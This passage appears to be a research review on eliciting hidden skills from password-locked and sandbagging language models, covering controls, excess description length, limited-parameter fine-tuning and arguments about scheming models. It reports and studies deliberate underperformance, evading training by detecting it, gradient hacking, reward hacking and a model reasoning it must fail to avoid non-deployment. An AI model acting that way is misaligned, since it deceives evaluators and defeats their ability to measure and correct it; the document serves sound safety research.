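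The researchers' best guess is that password examples keep the good behaviour salient, since each one gives the model practice at answering well. Greenblatt and colleagues had used the same idea to explain why unlocking spreads between domains, but here the researchers changed something that should affect salience and saw the predicted result.

The evidence has a gap, though, because lowering the share of password examples can also raise the number of examples of bad behaviour, which might itself strengthen the lock. The results on the 15 backdoors make this less likely, since training them for longer did not make them more robust past a certain point. A cleaner test would fix the number of examples of bad behaviour and change only the number of password examples.

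Another possible explanation is the single internal switch between good and poor answers described earlier. Password examples would teach the model this switch, and later training would flip it. But once the switch works, more password examples should make little difference. The effect of their proportion therefore fits salience somewhat better, although training on more of them might also make the switch easier to flip.

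Password examples can't be the whole cause of easy unlocking either. In the experiments with a few weak answers, performance rose even in models that had never seen a password. Those models had been good at mathematics before they learned to imitate a weaker model, and that earlier skill may have been salient enough to unlock easily without password examples.

Half of the examples that Greenblatt and colleagues used to lock models in 2024 paired the password with a good answer. If the finding on Qwen3-32B carries over, models locked with fewer password examples would need more demonstrations to unlock than the handful that sufficed in 2024.

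Leaving out the password examples would cause a different problem, because they preserve the skill during locking. If the model then fails to improve, a researcher who has no score with the password can't tell whether the lock is strong or the skill is lost. The best compromise is probably to use the fewest password examples that keep the score with the password at the original model's level.

### Locking a model from scratch

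Most locked models start out with the skill and learn to hide it during a short period of fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so Greenblatt and colleagues asked whether a lock would be harder to open if the model had been trained with it from the start. Training a large model from scratch was too expensive, so they trained transformers with 18 million parameters on an artificial task.

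The task uses 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four other digits. The prompt names the functions to apply and gives a starting row of digits. The model must apply the functions in order, each to the previous result, and write the row after each step. For example, if the prompt names functions 3 and 5 and the starting row 1 6 1 8, the model might have to write 0 9 0 7 and then 0 0 7 9. The password is a single token at the start of the prompt.

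The strong policy always computes the right answer. The weak policy applies 16 of the 32 functions correctly, but for the other 16 it copies the digits unchanged. When a problem has two functions chosen at random, the weak policy applies both correctly only about a quarter of the time, so it gets roughly three quarters of such problems wrong.

The researchers locked one group of models from scratch, training them only on a mixture of good answers with the password and poor answers without it. They trained the other group on correct answers first and then locked it by fine-tuning on the same kind of mixture. The models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score. Among the fine-tuned models, those locked with more data were also harder to unlock.

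If the multiplier applied to larger models, a task that now takes four demonstrations would take eight to sixteen, which an evaluator could still write by hand. A task like MMLU, which already takes a few hundred, might need more than a thousand. But the toy task is very different from either, and nobody has measured the multiplier on a full-sized language model.

Training on weak answers slightly unlocked the fine-tuned toy models but not those locked from scratch, though Greenblatt and colleagues call this result somewhat preliminary. Both groups had learned to give good answers with the password, but only the fine-tuned models had once given good answers without it. A little training may be enough to restore that earlier behaviour.

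Other changes to the lock mattered much less. The main experiments showed this for the choice of weak policy and for using Spanish text instead of a password. Reinforcement learning also worked about as well on the Spanish models as on ordinary ones, although the Spanish models have no password, so there is no with-password score to use as a ceiling.

Unlocking repeats the same few problems hundreds of times, and one attempt at a stronger lock tried to exploit this. If a model gives good answers only to problems it recognises, it could fit the demonstrations by learning to recognise their problems, and stay locked on all others. To try to create such a model, a researcher took about 7,000 ordinary examples of each kind and added a fixed set of problems, repeated many times, with good answers and no password. Two demonstrations repeated 200 times unlocked the model as easily as before. This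 doesn't rule out a lock of this type, because the model may never have learned a general rule about familiar problems.

### Circuit-broken models

Locked models usually learn to give a worse answer when the password is missing. Circuit-breaking, which other researchers developed to block harmful outputs, instead disrupts the internal activations that lead to an unwanted output. Hofstätter and colleagues used both methods to hide skills in Mistral models for *The Elicitation Game*, whose final version appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

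In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning and several other methods on two of these models: a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and an instruct model, which had also learned to follow instructions. The scores below are rounded to whole percentages.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
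|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer supplied | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the parameters | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Training selected attention heads only | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken models than on the corresponding password-locked ones in all four comparisons, so these scores are no evidence that circuit-breaking protects a hidden skill against training on demonstrations. They aren't enough to calculate what share of the gap fine-tuning closed, because they include neither the score with the password nor the score before any intervention.

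Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the ordinary locked models. Prompting alone brought the base model to 58%, so full fine-tuning left at least 30 points of ability unused. In 2024, by contrast, fine-tuning opened locks that could not be opened by putting solved examples in the prompt.

The type of question may be part of the explanation, since the study's benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and a few demonstrations had also done little on MMLU in 2024. The budgets Niyigaba and colleagues discuss include some of only four and 16 demonstrations. Individual runs also differed widely. Over five trials on the locked base model, the reported spread was 12 points for LoRA and 17 for full fine-tuning. The training method seems to matter too. In the last row of the table, the same number of demonstrations brought both locked models to about 52% when training changed only a small set of attention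 heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried switching off such heads without any demonstrations, choosing those whose links to related heads weakened most when the model underperformed. The four models scored between 26% and 61% when the researchers switched off these heads and supplied the start of the answer. When they only supplied the start of the answer, each model scored within one point of its earlier result.

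### Controls for a result from a few demonstrations

A researcher who reports that a few demonstrations unlocked a model should also train copies of the locked model on the same number of weak answers, with the same learning rate and number of passes. If the main result is the best score from several training lengths, the control score should be chosen the same way, since picking the best raises both. The weak answers should come from more than one model, because mediocre answers unlock some models far better than very poor ones do.

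Weak answers alone are not enough, though, because they keep teaching the model to answer badly and may hold the lock in place while other effects of the training weaken it. Unrelated text, such as the pirate data, does not reinforce the poor answers in this way. With both controls in hand, the researcher can estimate how much of the recovery depends on good answers:

$$\text{share due to good answers} = \frac{\text{score after good answers} - \text{higher control score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

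In the invented example from the start, a locked model scores 10%, the password raises its score to 50%, and good demonstrations raise it to 46%. Suppose weak answers raise it to 14% and pirate talk to 30%. Good demonstrations then close 90% of the 40-point gap, but only the 16 points above the pirate-talk score, or 40% of the gap, require good answers. An evaluator would still be right to use the good demonstrations, which gave the highest score without the password. But the controls change what the result implies about harder locks, because a lock that pirate talk can half undo is a poor test of any unlocking method.

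Training can also lower a model's ability, which can hide that it has unlocked something. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports that training on another model's answers often makes a model substantially worse, and tentatively attributes this to the unfamiliar style of reasoning the model is forced into. A small amount of further training on unrelated data restores the original style and recovers most of the loss. So a control that leaves the score flat may have both weakened the lock and damaged the skill. To check, the researcher can measure the score with the password again after training. If that score has fallen, the training has probably damaged the skill.

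The restoring step is itself training on unrelated data, so it needs controls too. The researcher should apply it to every copy, including those trained on weak answers or pirate talk, and to a benign model.

Finally, experiments should test the same demonstrations on several versions of the lock, with full-weight training as well as LoRA and with different proportions of password examples. Existing results cover only part of this programme. Greenblatt and colleagues varied the lock and tested weak answers, but only from the same tasks as the hidden skills. The auditing game included benign models and anti-refusal training, but its demonstrations were all correct answers. Running the missing controls on models of the size used in 2024 would take little compute.

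## Theory and measurement of recovered versus newly taught skill

Researchers can confirm that a locked model had a skill before unlocking by testing it with the password. They can't run this check on an ordinary model, so a higher score after fine-tuning may mean that the training elicited an existing skill or taught a new one.

Recovering a skill and teaching a new one carry different risks. If a dangerous skill is already in the model, someone with a few good examples and little computing power may be able to bring it out. Teaching the skill to a model that lacks it usually takes more data.

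### Why a few examples suggest recovery

If training on one C++ program raises a model's score on hundreds of unrelated exercises by 40 points, most of the knowledge used to solve them must have come from the model's earlier training, because one program doesn't contain it.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes after fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the versions with 1.5 billion and seven billion parameters gained little or got worse. If the 29 solutions had been enough to teach reasoning, the smaller models should have gained more from them. This doesn't prove that the largest model could already reason, because larger models may also learn new things from fewer examples.

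A few examples can also raise a score by teaching something small that the test happens to require, such as the right format for tool calls. The model then learns the format, which lets it use a skill it already had.

Sometimes a single example contains everything a model needs to do well on the test, as with the predictable tic-tac-toe opponent in the auditing game. In a full game, the player who moves first has at most $9 \times 7 \times 5 \times 3 \times 1 = 945$ possible sequences of moves, so specifying one takes fewer than ten bits.

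The number of examples is therefore only a rough guide. A better measure would count how much useful information the model took from them.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one, and after each answer they both train their copies on it in the same way. The higher the probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it.

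Excess description length (EDL) is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus what the same number of new answers would cost once training has finished:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the question and answer in the $i$-th one. The model has parameters $\theta_{i-1}$ after training on the first $i-1$ demonstrations, so $\theta_0$ denotes its parameters before any training. The loss $\ell$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is also the number of bits needed to send that answer. The final parameters $\theta^*$ may come after many more passes over the same data, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is their average loss on new examples.

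Only the first pass counts towards the sum, because Bob already has the answers after that. An evaluator can calculate EDL from a set of test questions and the losses recorded during the first pass.

Donoway and colleagues prove several properties:

- EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the model worse at predicting new examples.
- If the answers are random, EDL is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help the model predict new ones.
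- As $n$ grows, EDL per example approaches an older measure, surplus description length, provided that training approaches the best achievable loss. The older measure subtracts that best loss, which is usually unknown.
- EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should hold it fixed.

They also show how EDL relates to the improvement from training. Write $L(\theta)$ for a model's expected loss on a new example and $\bar{L}$ for the average of this loss over the models that encode the answers during the first pass. Then

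$$L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}[L(\theta^*)] = \bigl(L(\theta_0) - \bar{L}\bigr) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}]}{n}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible training sets. If each step improves the model on average, the first term on the right can't be negative, so EDL per example is at most the total drop in loss.

The assumption about training steps may not hold in the unlocking experiments, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on a single demonstration up to 1,024 times, and memorisation can break it. A model trained this way may favour one style of program so strongly that it gives other correct programs a very low probability. Its EDL could then be negative even though it solves far more problems than before.

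### Eliciting and teaching in a worked example

Two of the paper's toy models show how EDL should differ between eliciting and teaching. In the first, the model can already apply eight rules for answering a set of questions and assigns each an equal probability of being the one the user wants. Each rule gives a different answer to every question, so the first correct answer has a probability of 1/8 and takes three bits to encode. That answer also identifies the rule, so later answers take no bits and EDL stays at three bits however many demonstrations follow.

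In the second toy model, the learner must acquire $K$ separate concepts, and each demonstration covers one of them at random. Knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. Write $u$ for the average number of demonstrations per concept. Expected EDL per demonstration is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}]}{n} \approx \Delta\left(\frac{1 - e^{-u}}{u} - e^{-u}\right), \qquad u = \frac{n}{K}$$

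The table compares the two cases, with 100 concepts worth one bit each in the teaching case.

| Demonstrations | Eliciting, total bits | Eliciting, bits per demonstration | Teaching, total bits | Teaching, bits per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 3 | 0.02 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.006 | 96 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.10 |

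Donoway and colleagues predict these shapes for real models. When training elicits a skill the model already has, EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches a new skill, EDL per example may first rise, because the model has to cover much of the material before it can predict new examples well. In the toy case, it peaks at about $1.79K$ demonstrations.

A small total EDL does not show that a skill was elicited rather than taught. After ten demonstrations, the total is lower for teaching than for eliciting, but only because the model being taught has still learned very little. An evaluator has to compare EDL with the improvement in performance that accompanied it. The starting point also matters, since an evaluator who begins with 500 demonstrations will see EDL per demonstration fall in both cases.

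On average, a yes-or-no answer can't convey more than one bit about which rule is correct. This qualifies Donoway and colleagues' use of the eight-rule example to argue that one answer can resolve many bits of uncertainty even if the answer itself carries few. If four rules give "yes" and four give "no", one answer still leaves four possible rules. A "yes" could single out one rule only if the other seven all gave "no", and such a surprising "yes" would itself carry three bits. Long worked solutions don't have this one-bit limit, which fits the finding that one program can unlock a model while it takes hundreds of MMLU's single-letter answers to do so.

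### Measurements on real models

*Bits That Count*, which appears to be the companion empirical paper, reports that eliciting a skill a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from one example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

Donoway and colleagues preview the companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The models tested include Llama 3 with one to eight billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. The predicted shapes appeared in both model families, and randomly shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero.

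In the most relevant experiment, researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, before measuring how much information it needed for the target task. This prior teaching reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the one for teaching to the one for eliciting. As with a password-locked model, the researchers knew the skill was there because they had put it there. This is better evidence than a comparison between tasks a model seems to know and tasks it doesn't, because those tasks could differ in other ways.

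Another way to estimate how much a model learned is to count the parameters that have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier study led by Donoway, trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. That is very little space to encode a new skill, but it may be enough for an answer format.

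### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this idea into an auditing method. They fine-tune a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters. Another language model then grades new answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they show the behaviour. The result is a ratio:

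$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}$$

A behaviour the model is already inclined towards should reach a high ratio at a small fraction. To interpret the ratio, the researchers run the same procedure on other behaviours or models.

Their best-known natural case is Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google that tends to express apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation. They trained it on 450 examples of distressed answers to puzzles and, as controls, on answers in modern Greek and answers full of bird references. They used LoRA, so $p$ is a fraction of the added parameters and a much smaller fraction of the whole model. With 5% of these parameters, the ratio was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls. The control behaviours needed at least 25% to reach a comparable level.

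The 0.89 ratio overstates the result somewhat because it doesn't subtract the starting score. Gemma scored 15 for distress before any training, 35 after training with 5% of the parameters, and 39 after training with all of them. A model that had learned nothing would still get 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score gives 20/24, or about 0.83. Full training had also peaked at 61 before falling back to 39, and the 5% run covered less than half of the rise to that peak. The difference between distress and the controls is still clear, since both controls stayed below 1 point.

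For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, Kane and colleagues checked their method against an automated prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues. The search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it hadn't run. It had found none that made the model lash out in anger, in around a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, in about 920,000. At 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. All three behaviours started at 1 point or less, so the starting score hardly affects these ratios.

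The agreement is encouraging, but the behaviours may also differ in how hard they are to teach. Safety training may have made anger and drug recommendations especially hard to teach. The examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the false claims about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the others.

The best fraction also varies. When Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with two other models instead of comparing behaviours, Gemma needed 15 to 25% to match its fully trained distress score. In a separate set of seven models with implanted behaviours, the contrast with an ordinary model was clearest at 10 to 20%. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which fraction to use, and the researchers haven't established how often the method gives false positives or misses a behaviour.

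### What a test on locked models would have to show

These experiments tested behaviours rather than locked skills. Gemma can presumably write good Greek when a user asks for it, yet training 5% of the added parameters on Greek answers did not make it answer English questions in Greek. The method seems to measure a model's inclinations more than its abilities. A locked model can solve hard problems but is inclined not to without the password, so it isn't clear whether its skill would emerge as easily as Gemma's distress or as slowly as its Greek answers.

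A proper test would compare three kinds of model: locked models, models that lack the skill, and models that have the skill but underperform for an innocent reason, such as misunderstanding the answer format. The small transformers trained on 32 digit functions would be a good place to start because they need little compute. Researchers could train some of them only on the weak policy's answers, so that they never learn the other 16 functions, and compare them with models locked from scratch.

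Researchers should score the method by the share of the gap it closes, which, unlike $R$, subtracts the starting score. They should also choose the fraction of parameters on one set of models and test it on another. To detect hidden skills, the method would have to restore most of a locked model's performance at a fraction that produces little improvement in models without the skill. To detect locks, it would also have to produce little improvement in the benign models that have the skill.

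### Whether either measure could reduce false alarms

Neither measure is likely to prevent the false alarms that arise when benign models improve after one demonstration, as several did in the auditing game. With a single demonstration, only the starting model encodes an answer, so $\bar{L}$ equals $L(\theta_0)$. Under the equation for improvement, expected EDL is then just the drop in loss, which expresses the improvement in bits but adds no information about its cause.

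An evaluator with more demonstrations could plot the whole curve, but it probably would not distinguish a locked model from a benign one that misunderstood the answer format. Both have a skill that training can bring out with little information, so both curves should look like eliciting.

Donoway and colleagues recommend teaching the format separately or scoring only the part of the answer that reflects the skill. This could remove some false alarms, such as those caused by Maple's trouble with tool calls. But Oak's lock worked mainly by making the model write malformed tool calls, so the same correction could make Oak look benign.

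Limited-parameter fine-tuning has a similar weakness. If training 10 to 100 parameters can recover up to half of the gap in ordinary models, a large gain from few parameters isn't a reliable sign of a lock. Comparisons with other models and tasks might still distinguish locked models from ordinary ones, but only the experiment with benign models can show whether they do.

EDL looks more useful when a model improves after hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, as on MMLU, because that much training could plausibly have taught the skill. A rise in EDL per example would be a reason not to conclude that the model had been hiding the skill.

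## Arguments and observations about models that sandbag on their own

In all the unlocking experiments so far, researchers trained the model to underperform. A model that underperforms on its own might respond differently to demonstrations, and there seems to be no confirmed example to test. Researchers therefore rely mostly on argument to judge what the results imply about such models. Most of these arguments concern scheming models, which pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others.

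### Why training should work on a scheming model

Suppose a scheming model is asked a question from a test of bioweapons knowledge. It may guess that its developers would never train it on such a question, and so give a weak but plausible answer. Roger and Greenblatt argue that evaluators can prevent this by training the model on good answers to questions of the same kind. If the model cooperates and predicts the good answers as well as it can, training may leave its goals much as they were. If it keeps giving those answers a low probability, training will change it until it gives them a higher one, and the change might affect its goals, its beliefs about the world or something else.

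The arithmetic of training shows why resisting is hard. A language model computes a score $z$ for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives the demonstration's next token a probability $p$, each training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The push is 0.05 for a model that already gives the token a probability of 95%, and 0.99, about twenty times as strong, for a model that gives it 1%. A model can avoid large changes only if it already predicts the good answer.

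During fine-tuning, however, the model predicts each token after reading the earlier part of an answer that someone else wrote, so it could continue a good answer well and still begin its own answers badly. Roger and Greenblatt allow for this possibility, in which the model notices whether it is writing or being trained. They also allow for gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates how training changes it, and for future architectures on which this kind of training works badly or not at all.

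Evaluators also need enough good demonstrations, written in roughly the way the model itself would do the task. Roger and Greenblatt think evaluators may be unable to get them if the task takes superhuman skill or a style of reasoning that people don't understand. Evaluators often have another model write the demonstrations, as in most of the experiments. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out that a misaligned model might write bad ones on purpose.

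Finally, the argument works best if good answers are salient to the model, which Roger and Greenblatt think is probably true of scheming models with current architectures. This is plausible for a model that works out the right answer and then withholds it, but less clear for one that imitates a weaker model from the first word without working out the right answer.

Roger and Greenblatt call their results a moderate reason to think that scheming models could not sandbag effectively on tasks like those in the experiments if developers take countermeasures. They also see a small reason to expect less scheming, since training that removes a scheming model's sandbagging may also reduce its scheming.

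### Good answers the model has never seen

Throughout locking, a model is trained to give good answers whenever the password appears, but a scheming model may never have seen a good answer. For example, if it could hack better than any human, its training data would contain no examples of hacking at that level, and it would have to reach good answers through general reasoning. Roger worries more about this difference than about the possibility that locks are shallow because researchers add them late in training.

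Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model may be very unlikely to answer well without the password and still be more likely to do so than a model with a naturally hidden skill. This difference matters because training can bring out a skill more easily when a good answer is already fairly likely. The finding that locks are harder to remove when researchers use fewer password examples supports this concern.

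Other results make this concern less serious. One model was locked to do badly only in Spanish, and training on a few good Spanish solutions unlocked it, although it had seen none during locking. However, it was still trained on good English solutions during locking, and its original training may have included Spanish mathematics. In the code task, Roger and Greenblatt also briefly tried making several kinds of poor answer more familiar to the model before locking it, which had very small effects.

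Roger has proposed a cleaner test using mathematics in Welsh. Few people write worked solutions in Welsh, so language models are probably good at Welsh mathematics only because they are good at both mathematics and Welsh. Researchers could train a model to do badly at Welsh mathematics while preserving both underlying skills, then see how many demonstrations it takes to restore the model's performance. He had not run the experiment when he described it in January 2025.

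### Whether the lock is just a switch

A password-locked model needs only a simple rule to decide when to hide its skills, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that other models may hide skills for reasons that depend on context in much more complicated ways. If a few demonstrations work by changing a single mechanism, they may do little to a model that has no single mechanism to change.

Roger argued in *Password-locked models* that deceptive models and password-locked models might be more alike inside than they seem. A deceptive model has to determine whether a task is hard enough to fail on purpose, and whether some clue in the prompt means it should try. A locked model that hides only its ability on hard tasks has to determine the same two things. Either model could then have a point in its computation that determines whether it tries, and training could change the model at that point without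 anyone knowing what the clue is.

A password is one fixed phrase, while many different prompts might lead a deceptive model to act. This is a good reason not to use locked models to judge how well a search for prompts would work. This difference matters less for fine-tuning, which doesn't require the evaluator to find the password or prompt.

Fine-tuning can undo more than one kind of lock. In *The Elicitation Game*, it restored the code-generation skill of circuit-broken models, whose lock works differently, while prompting and activation steering (adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations) failed. But researchers had trained this lock into a finished model too, and sandbagging that formed during the original training might be more entangled with everything else the model learned. The only direct evidence on that point is the toy experiment in which models locked from scratch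 took more demonstrations to unlock.

### Deciding to sandbag from context

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives a related reason for caution. Unlike Cedar and Oak, a model that was not directly trained to sandbag would have to decide whether to sandbag, on which tasks, and how to do it convincingly.

In the simplest case, a model that sandbags on its own might reason that it is taking a test, that a high score would lead to restrictions, that it wants to avoid restrictions, and that it should therefore fail. A demonstration contradicts only the last step, but training could make the model match the demonstration by weakening any of the earlier steps. If the model comes to care less about restrictions, it should stop sandbagging on other tests too, but if it only learns that failing is pointless on this kind of test, it may keep sandbagging elsewhere. Experiments on password-locked models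 can't show which outcome is more likely, because those models have no such reasoning to alter.

Evaluators can look for the same reasoning, since current models do much of their thinking in writing before they answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that monitoring this text may be the best hope of catching a model that sandbags. Its red team trained sandbagging into its models directly because future models may not need to write such reasoning down, though the paper says this assumption is probably too cautious for models of its time.

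The paper also proposes an experiment closer to the real problem, in which researchers would train a model on invented documents, a method known to change what models believe, and let it develop its own strategy. The documents might describe a company that retrains any model with a high score in biology. If the model sandbagged in response, unlocking it would provide better evidence about scheming than unlocking Cedar did.

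### Influence over how training generalises

The 2024 results on transfer depended on what locked models happened to learn from demonstrations, and nobody was trying to make them learn something narrower. A scheming model might try to limit its own learning in this way. In 2023, before the transfer experiments, Roger wrote that removing a lock on one task might also remove it on another, but that this might not be true of deceptive models.

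The first half of the prediction was right for most of the locked models, with Oak as the main exception. The second half is untested, but it could be true of a model Roger describes in his talk, which knows that its evaluators have good solutions for programming problems but not for mathematics. This model does its best on programming and sandbags only on mathematics, so programming demonstrations would have nothing to correct, much as reasoning questions had nothing to correct in Oak.

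His remedy is to choose at random which tests to write demonstrations for, so that the model can't plan around the choice. Suppose there are 20 tests, a model sandbags on four of them, and the evaluators write demonstrations for five. The chance that they miss all four is

$$\binom{16}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} = \frac{4368}{15504} \approx 28\%$$

In the other 72% of cases, the evaluators train on at least one test where the model is sandbagging. This helps with the remaining tests only if unlocking the model on one test also unlocks it on others. The evaluators must also be able to write demonstrations for any test that comes up, so they can't use the method if a test is too hard for them.

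Roger and Greenblatt suggest using iterative malign initialisation to stop experiments from relying on lucky generalisation. A red team would retrain the locked model at intervals during the unlocking, so that the red team, rather than chance, determines what the model has learned so far. Each version it hands over would have to fit the training answers about as well as a model really trained on them, so the red team couldn't simply restore the original lock. Roger and Greenblatt think that safety guarantees for reinforcement learning on possible schemers will require something like this. They see a reasonable chance that their own reinforcement learning results are considerably too optimistic about such models.

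Training on poor answers raised some password-locked models' scores, for reasons nobody fully understands. Roger and Greenblatt expect such oddities to be less common in a scheming model, so this result may not apply to models that sandbag on their own.

### The 2024 forecast

Some differences from locked models favour the evaluator. Roger and Greenblatt note that smarter models generally learn from fewer examples, and that a model clever enough to scheme would be smarter than the ones they locked. Training might also easily change the goals or beliefs that cause the sandbagging. Whether it can is probably the largest uncertainty in the argument, and experiments on locked models provide little evidence about it.

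On balance, the post predicts that scheming models would unlock quickly. If the scheming model is a language model similar to current ones, it forecasts that 100 optimal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on every set of tasks as narrow as MATH. The post gives the probability as "p=0.8%", but the same sentence describes quick unlocking as likely, so the figure is almost certainly a typo for 0.8, or 80%.

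The locked model scored about 3% on MATH without the password and 45% with it, so closing 95% of the gap would mean reaching about 43%. The 2024 models came close to this after one to four demonstrations, so the forecast's limit of 100 for a scheming model is at least 25 times as many. The forecast still includes a one in five chance that some narrow task would need more than 100.

The forecast applies only when evaluators have optimal demonstrations, which they may not. Roger's assessment from early 2025 takes this into account by dividing models by ability. He thinks that preventing sandbagging is easy for models below human level and may be easy for those at about human level. For superintelligent models, he calls elicitation "brutal" and recommends against relying on it, because nobody could write the demonstrations, reinforcement learning might never stumble on good answers, and the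 models might find ways to keep training from working.

### Sandbagging in models without a lock

Researchers have seen language models underperform deliberately without any special training. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model in its system prompt to answer a question wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming, the model gave wrong answers to questions that it readily answered correctly under control instructions. This showed that models can underperform selectively on request, but not that they would choose to do so.

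Meinke and colleagues came closer to that in the same year. They gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly, but they did not tell it to fail. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the model scored worse than it did without the warning about deployment, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The experimenters supplied both the goal and the threat to that goal, so the model only had to work out that it should underperform.

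*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperform more when the text around a task strongly suggests that they are being tested and that the result will have consequences, even though the models had not been trained to deceive. The experimenters searched for contexts with this effect, so the result shows how much a prompt can lower a model's performance rather than how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

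*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the leading models of December 2025 already had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires. They could recognise tests, behave differently during them, imitate weaker systems, and scheme in scenarios built to provoke it. According to the paper, models without special training probably could not reliably sandbag without being detected, but it offers no strong assurance of this. Leading models have become much more capable since then.

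### Demonstrations against instructed sandbagging

*Supervised fine tuning as a method for training based AI* describes an attempt to remove this kind of sandbagging with demonstrations. A red team instructed gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to give convincing but wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The instruction stayed in place during training and testing, as a substitute for a scheming model's goals. A blue team then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, most of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

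After training on 10 to 100 correct answers, the model almost never gave the wrong answer that the red team had asked for. Its score stopped rising after about ten answers, at 50% to 90% of its normal performance, depending on who had written them. On a second set of questions, Super GPQA, training took roughly ten times as many examples.

Most of the missing performance was ability that training had destroyed. Training had brought out most of the ability that remained, but when the researchers removed the instruction and asked the trained model to solve the problems, it did worse than the original. This damage matters for the forecast of 95%, which assumes demonstrations that suit the model. Training on answers from a different model may stop the sandbagging without bringing performance to that level.

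Unlike in the 2024 experiments, the quality of the answers hardly mattered. Answers from a Qwen model that solved only 10% of the problems worked nearly as well as answers from one that solved 55%. To check whether any answer other than the one the red team requested would break the attack, the researchers changed the instruction to ask for any wrong answer, then trained one copy on only right answers and another on only wrong answers. Both copies recovered about equally.

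They suspect that the model detects whether the writer was trying to be right. A less interesting possibility is that the training taught the model to ignore its instructions. Training on pirate talk did this to models whose backdoor was only a system prompt. If so, the result is weak evidence about a model that sandbags because of its own goals, which it can't ignore as easily as instructions.

The red team then told the model to answer correctly during training and wrongly afterwards. In one version, a label in the prompt indicated whether the model was in training. In the other, the model was to fail only on geometry, and the blue team had demonstrations only for other subjects. With demonstrations from Claude, performance reached 50 to 60% of normal in these tests, compared with about 90% at best when the red team didn't use this strategy.

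The geometry version is close to the situation in Roger's 2023 prediction. The model was already trying on every problem used for demonstrations, which weakened transfer, but its geometry performance still partly recovered. This was a better result than with Oak, whose capture-the-flag score didn't change. An instruction in a prompt may be easier to overcome than a trained lock.

A real scheming model would have no label to rely on. In a few small experiments, the researchers told gpt-oss-20b to behave well only when the text so far looked like someone else's writing, as it does during training on demonstrations. The model failed, and the researchers think the task was too hard for it but might not be for a leading model.

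*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studies tasks for which evaluators have only mediocre answers and imperfect grading. Its models had learned through training to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning on the mediocre answers, used as demonstrations, broke the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then recovered full performance. Neither method was reliable alone, and reinforcement learning without the demonstrations almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model earns high grades by exploiting flaws in the grading.

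In both studies, the experimenters caused the sandbagging, either by asking the model to do it or by training it to. No one seems to have published a case of using demonstrations on a model that had started to sandbag on its own.

### Schemers, developers and accidents

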